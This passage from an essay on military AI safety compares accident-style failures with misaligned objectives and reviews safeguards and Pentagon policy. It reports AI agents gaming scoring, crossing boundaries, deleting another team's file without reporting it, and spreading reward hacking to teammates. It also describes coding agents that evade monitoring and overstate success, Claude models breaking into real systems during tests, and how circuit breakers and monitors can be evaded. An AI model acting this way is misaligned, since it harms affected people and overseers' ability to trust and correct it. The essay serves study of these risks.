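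### What a repeatable rate of cheating reveals

The company incidents are few, and their circumstances differ. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has measured a milder version of the same behavior under fixed conditions. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often each of 20 models cheats as an agent on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

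The cheating rates run from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Chance interaction is a very poor explanation for the high rates. If cheating required three independent slips, each of which happened in one run out of 20, all three would coincide in one run out of 8,000. To produce a rate of 62.8 percent, each slip would have to happen in about 86 percent of runs, which would make it the system's normal behavior.

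A weakness confined to particular scenarios is harder to rule out when a model's average cheating rate is low. A model that cheated in one out of five runs of a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would average 0.8 percent. A model that cheated at random in one out of 125 runs across all 25 scenarios would have the same average. Only the first model has a repeatable weakness that an engineer could find and fix.

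A stable rate does not prove that a misaligned objective is at work either, since dice and faulty power supplies also have stable rates. Two other features of the results are more informative. The tasks are the same for every model, so the differences must come largely from the models. Rates for Google's models alone range from 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon to 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The errors also tend to make the agent look as if it did better at its task, whereas random faults would usually make it do worse.

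Reward hacking rates still depend heavily on the tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tested 13 models on a different set of tasks, found rates from 0 to 13.9 percent. The rates also depend on what other agents do. Across 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A tendency that testers measure in one agent can therefore contribute to a cascade among several.

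### From civilian tests to military systems

None of these percentages can be applied to a weapon or a command network, because they describe particular versions of general-purpose models, often in situations that researchers designed to elicit misbehavior. Even in civilian use, the rates can differ greatly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring and severe misrepresentation of success, each in about 2 percent of sessions.

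The Claude incidents are also not enough to calculate a meaningful rate. Six of the first 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed ended in a break-in, or about one in 23,500. But the rate should include only runs that combined an open connection with a task the model could not finish, and Anthropic has not said how many of the other runs did.

The tests show that the tendency to cheat exists in the kind of model that defense ministries have been buying. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about more serious settings. That is plausible, but the tracker did not test it. An agent might be more careful when the stakes are obviously high, as Opus 4.7 was after somebody clearly forbade the attack. The damage could also grow even if models cheated no more often. The Decoder reports AISI's warning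 that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more harmful.

Some of Anthropic's reassurances do not apply to armed forces. Anthropic considers this behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and it found that the filters on a released model would have blocked the three main incidents. A military cyber unit would order an agent to carry out cyberattacks and would probably need those filters turned off.

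Military agents could also confuse simulation with reality. The Claude models mistook reality for a simulation, the reverse of NORAD's training-tape alarm in 1979. Anthropic suspects that training mostly in simulated settings may incline its models to assume they are in a simulation when unsure. Armed forces would also have to train their agents largely on simulations, and they often hold exercises on the equipment they would use in combat. An agent with the same tendency might treat a live system as part of an exercise.

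## Which safety measures address which kind of failure

Armed forces could deal with an agent that might mistake a live system for an exercise by cutting its connections, making people approve its actions, testing it more, or not using it at all. Several measures that work well against chance combinations of faults do little to restrain a system pursuing its own objective.

At the end of his 1984 book, Perrow sorted whole technologies by how much harm they could do and how much it would cost to manage without them. He wanted society to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power because he thought their risks outweighed any reasonable benefit. He proposed restricting some marine transport and genetic engineering, which were too useful to give up but riskier than necessary. He proposed tolerating and improving chemical plants, aviation, mining and cars, which modest efforts could make safer.

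A technology's place on Perrow's grid does not determine which group it belongs in. Commercial aircraft are in the same cell as nuclear plants, yet he would keep aircraft because a crash kills hundreds of people at most and there is no good substitute for flying. Military AI is harder to sort because the term covers repair scheduling as well as missile warning. A better starting point, from Maas's 2018 paper on AI accidents, is to derive precautions from the operational features that make a technology prone to normal accidents. Under that approach, a neural network that sorts photographs overnight would need different precautions once someone connected it to a missile battery.

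### Delay and circuit breakers

Delay restores some slack, but it helps only if people can use the time to learn something. In June 1980 the duty officers needed about three minutes to dismiss the false warning, and they could use that time to ask NORAD what its sensors showed.

A circuit breaker stops a process automatically when a measurement passes a limit, so nobody has to understand the fault first. Suppose a missile battery has 16 interceptors ready, and its breaker stops it from firing after five launches in a minute until an officer resets the breaker. If a fault makes the battery fire at everything, the breaker saves 11 interceptors and perhaps several friendly aircraft. If 20 real missiles arrive within that minute, the battery can engage only five unless the officer resets the breaker in time. An enemy who knew the limit could also trip the breaker with five cheap decoys. Stock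 exchanges can halt trading more easily because a pause leaves nobody undefended. Even there, researchers dispute whether the halt ended the crash of 2010.

A pause does not change a system's goal, so the system will go back to pursuing it afterwards unless somebody has used the time to investigate. The Claude incidents left plenty of time to intervene, but nobody was watching. A system that scores lower while it is stopped also has a reason to avoid being stopped, so engineers should put the breaker in separate equipment that the system cannot alter.

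### Limits on area and ammunition

A small fuel tank or magazine limits the damage whatever the cause of the failure, and it needs no sensor to detect the failure. A drone that flies at 100 kilometers an hour with 30 minutes of fuel can reach targets up to 50 kilometers away, an area of about 7,900 square kilometers. With 10 minutes of fuel, it can reach an area of about 870 square kilometers. Cutting the flight time by two-thirds therefore removes eight-ninths of the area in which the drone could hit something by mistake.

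A geographic boundary written into the software is less dependable, because the weapon has to determine its own position. Enemies jam satellite navigation, and crossing the International Date Line disabled the F-22s' navigation.

These limits also don't protect people inside the area. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years earlier. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." A friendly soldier or a farmer in that area would have had no protection. Commanders can also offset the limits. An army that cuts each drone's magazine from eight rounds to two but buys four times as many drones has the same number of rounds in the air.

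Physical limits are among the best protections against a weapon with a misaligned objective, because a drone with two rounds can fire only two, whatever its objective. The equivalent for an AI agent is to restrict which passwords and network connections it has. Anthropic thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four Claude incidents. An agent that advises people is harder to limit, because it can do harm through what they do with its advice.

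### Backups that fail differently

Independent sensors helped officers reject the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, although running them through the same software can make them fail together.

Nuclear forces want few missed attacks and few false alarms, but adding a backup sensor cannot by itself reduce both. Suppose each of two independent sensors detects 99 percent of real attacks. If officers act only when both agree, they will face fewer false alarms but miss about 2 percent of attacks instead of 1 percent. If they act when either raises an alarm, they will miss only 1 attack in 10,000 but face about twice as many false alarms as with one sensor. A backup can also create a new hazard, as the armed bomber over Thule did.

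A second AI system can check the first only if it has its own evidence. Anthropic's monitoring program caught far less when it could read the reasoning of the model it was checking. Two models with similar training might also share a misaligned objective, in which case their agreement would provide little assurance.

### Human approval

Scharre calls having a person approve each attack "a natural fail-safe", because the weapon has to stop after each one, and a person who has seen it go wrong can refuse the next. He recommends "centaur" systems, which combine the machine's speed and precision with people's flexibility. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 partly support him, since people did stop the batteries, but only after the second shootdown.

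Approval fails when there are too many decisions or people accept them out of habit. An officer who has to approve 300 targets in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each if they take no breaks. Critics raised this problem at a hearing in Washington in September, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. In a 2019 article on arms control for military AI, Maas argued that many such systems would remain prone to normal accidents, so assurances of "meaningful human control" were largely inadequate.

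An approver can restrain a misaligned system only to the extent that they have evidence independent of it, such as the original footage or an assessment by an analyst who has not read the system's summary.

### Testing

Testing is good at finding faulty components and strong, repeatable tendencies, but poor at finding accidents that happen only when many unusual conditions coincide. As a result, people may place too much trust in a system that passes its tests.

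Repeated testing can make a pass meaningless. Suppose a flawed system passes a test one time in five, and its developers may run the test up to ten times, adjusting the system after each failure. Even if none of the adjustments fixes the flaw, the system has about an 89 percent chance of passing at least once. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping some tests secret and counting every attempt, which is easier if they do not work for the developer. The Pentagon's operational testing office does part of this job. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

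Testing is most useful when a misaligned objective causes visible bad behavior, such as the cheating that Gray Swan measured, and least useful when the system behaves well in tests but badly in service. Testers can catch more of these hidden failures by making tests resemble real work and continuing to check the system after deployment.

### Incident reporting, and how warnings become routine

Near-miss reports are the main way to learn without a disaster. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System offers a model, collecting anonymous reports without assigning blame. The Senate draft that Liang describes would create a military repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses involving autonomous weapons and AI.

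Reports don't help if people stop treating them as warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the *Challenger* disaster, called this the **normalization of deviance**. People repeatedly depart from a safety norm without anything terrible happening, until the departure becomes the norm.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, retell the shuttle's history to explain how this works. Engineers had recorded erosion of the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back, managers became more confident that they could accept the erosion. On the night before the launch, engineers from the booster's manufacturer warned that the seals might fail in the cold. Managers had once had to show that a launch was safe, but by then the engineers had to prove that it was dangerous. The managers overruled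 them, sincerely believing that the launch was safe.

The safe flights were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. *Challenger* broke up on the shuttle program's 25th mission. If every mission had carried a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, the program would still have had about a 38 percent chance of completing the first 24 safely.

Barkett and colleagues name four causes of this drift: pressure to produce, treating past success as proof of safety, information that stays within one department, and overseers who grow too close to the people they oversee. In a small example of such drift, the crew at Three Mile Island had learned to ignore a hot pipe.

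They argue that all four causes are at work in AI companies, but their evidence is thin. For example, they claim that people who want caution at these companies now carry the burden of proof. Three of the four works they cite for this claim, including a mathematical model of an AI race and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, were published between 2014 and 2018, too early to cover how companies decide to release today's models. They also cite resignations by safety researchers and changes to company safety policies, but they acknowledge that they have no "smoking gun" and that this evidence would also fit organizations that were learning under difficult conditions.

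Their historical cases are *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, all of which ended in disaster. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that the cases cannot show how often such drift ends in failure. To tell drift from learning, they propose comparing the dates of policy changes with outside events. Changes that follow new safety findings would suggest learning, while changes that follow a competitor's progress would suggest drift. They leave that test to future research.

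Their advice is sensible even if their diagnosis is wrong. They want organizations to answer safety objections in writing, require fresh evidence before each stage of deployment, and give someone who is not responsible for shipping a release the power to halt it. Without such rules, a repository of fault reports could make things worse, because a fault looks more routine the more often it is reported.

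Reporting is less effective against a misaligned objective, because a system that searches for ways to achieve that objective can use any harmful route left open after each repair. Engineers also have to ask what the system was pursuing, and they need records from equipment it doesn't control.

### Not deploying

A military can remove the risk of a particular use of AI by giving up that use. The United States similarly stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air in 1968 instead of looking for a safer way to do it. Leveson's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear command would work the same way.

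Restricting a system also gives up whatever good it would have done, and people will still make mistakes without it. Governments may also refuse to accept the restriction. Liang reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

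Keeping a system out of service does not prevent accidents while it is being built and tested. The models that broke into real companies in 2026 did so during tests, so a ban on field use would not have prevented any of those incidents.

The ratings in this table are judgments, not measurements.

| Measure | Against interacting failures | How it can backfire | Against a misaligned objective |
|---|---|---|---|
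| **Delay and circuit breakers** | Strong if people can learn something in time | Stops defenses during a real attack | Weak unless somebody investigates |
| **Limits on area and ammunition** | Cap the damage but don't prevent the failure | Commanders field more weapons | Strong for weapons, weaker for advisers |
| **Diverse backups** | Strong if truly independent | Add new hazards or missed attacks | Useful if the checker has its own evidence |
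| **Human approval** | Moderate | People approve out of habit | Depends on what else the approver knows |
| **Testing** | Weak for rare combinations | A pass creates too much trust | Good only if the behavior appears in tests |
| **Incident reporting** | Moderate but slow | Warnings become routine | Weak if engineers only close one route |
| **Not deploying** | Complete for that use | Gives up the benefits | Complete in service, none during development |

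### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets American policy on autonomous weapons and combines most of these measures. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision clarified the process without adding major new limits on developing such weapons.

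The directive's best-known rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Once somebody has activated a weapon, it may select and attack targets without a person approving each shot, but it must finish within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, look for unanticipated behavior, and test again after software changes. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before use.

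The senior review has wide exceptions. Weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden or massive attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. The Patriot appears to qualify. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, although AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* notes that the Pentagon must now report waivers to Congress. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the review works. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

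The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system, so it does not cover an agent that breaks into enemy networks or one that schedules repairs. A misaligned objective is the greater worry for general-purpose agents like these. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain that leads to an attack as a weapon system, which would extend the directive to more of the software that advises commanders.

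The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that, according to CSIS, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews of it. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the January 2023 version is still the latest confirmed version.

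Arms Control Today's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* quotes the memorandum's aim of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also finds that it adds restraints. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether anyone had properly analyzed the risk of friendly fire, given the short deadline. Yearly revisions would at least provide data for the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, because observers could compare each change with recent accidents and with rivals' progress.

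Congress may write its own rules. The Senate committee's draft would put the review process into law and require both a way for people to take manual control and records of how a system selected its targets. It would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress had not settled the matter by 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong protections.

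### Agreements between rivals

A national directive covers only one side of a confrontation. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposes confidence-building measures, which make rivals' behavior easier to predict without requiring them to disarm. One is an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 accord in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. Others include marking autonomous vehicles, keeping them out of certain areas, developing common testing standards, and maintaining strict human control over nuclear launch.

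Keeping autonomous vehicles out of an agreed area restores slack, because forces that are farther apart have longer to respond to each other's mistakes. It is also easier to verify than a promise about software, since a rival can see where a drone is but not how its program works. Marking a vessel as uncrewed could encourage an enemy to sink it, since doing so would kill nobody. None of these measures would correct a misaligned objective, though a hotline and some distance between forces could keep one side's malfunction from starting a war.

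Maas was fairly hopeful about agreements of this kind in his 2019 article, despite his doubts about human control. He argued from the history of nuclear weapons that established norms can slow the spread of a technology and that organized groups of experts can help bring about arms control.

Recent diplomacy has been less encouraging. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) cites a report based on anonymous sources about United Nations talks in Geneva in September. In the last 15 hours, American and Russian diplomats reportedly deleted wording that would have required AI weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. Governments were due to meet there again in mid-November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. If the report is right, American diplomats rejected a requirement much like the one in the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which requires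 autonomous weapons to "function as anticipated" before the Pentagon can use them.
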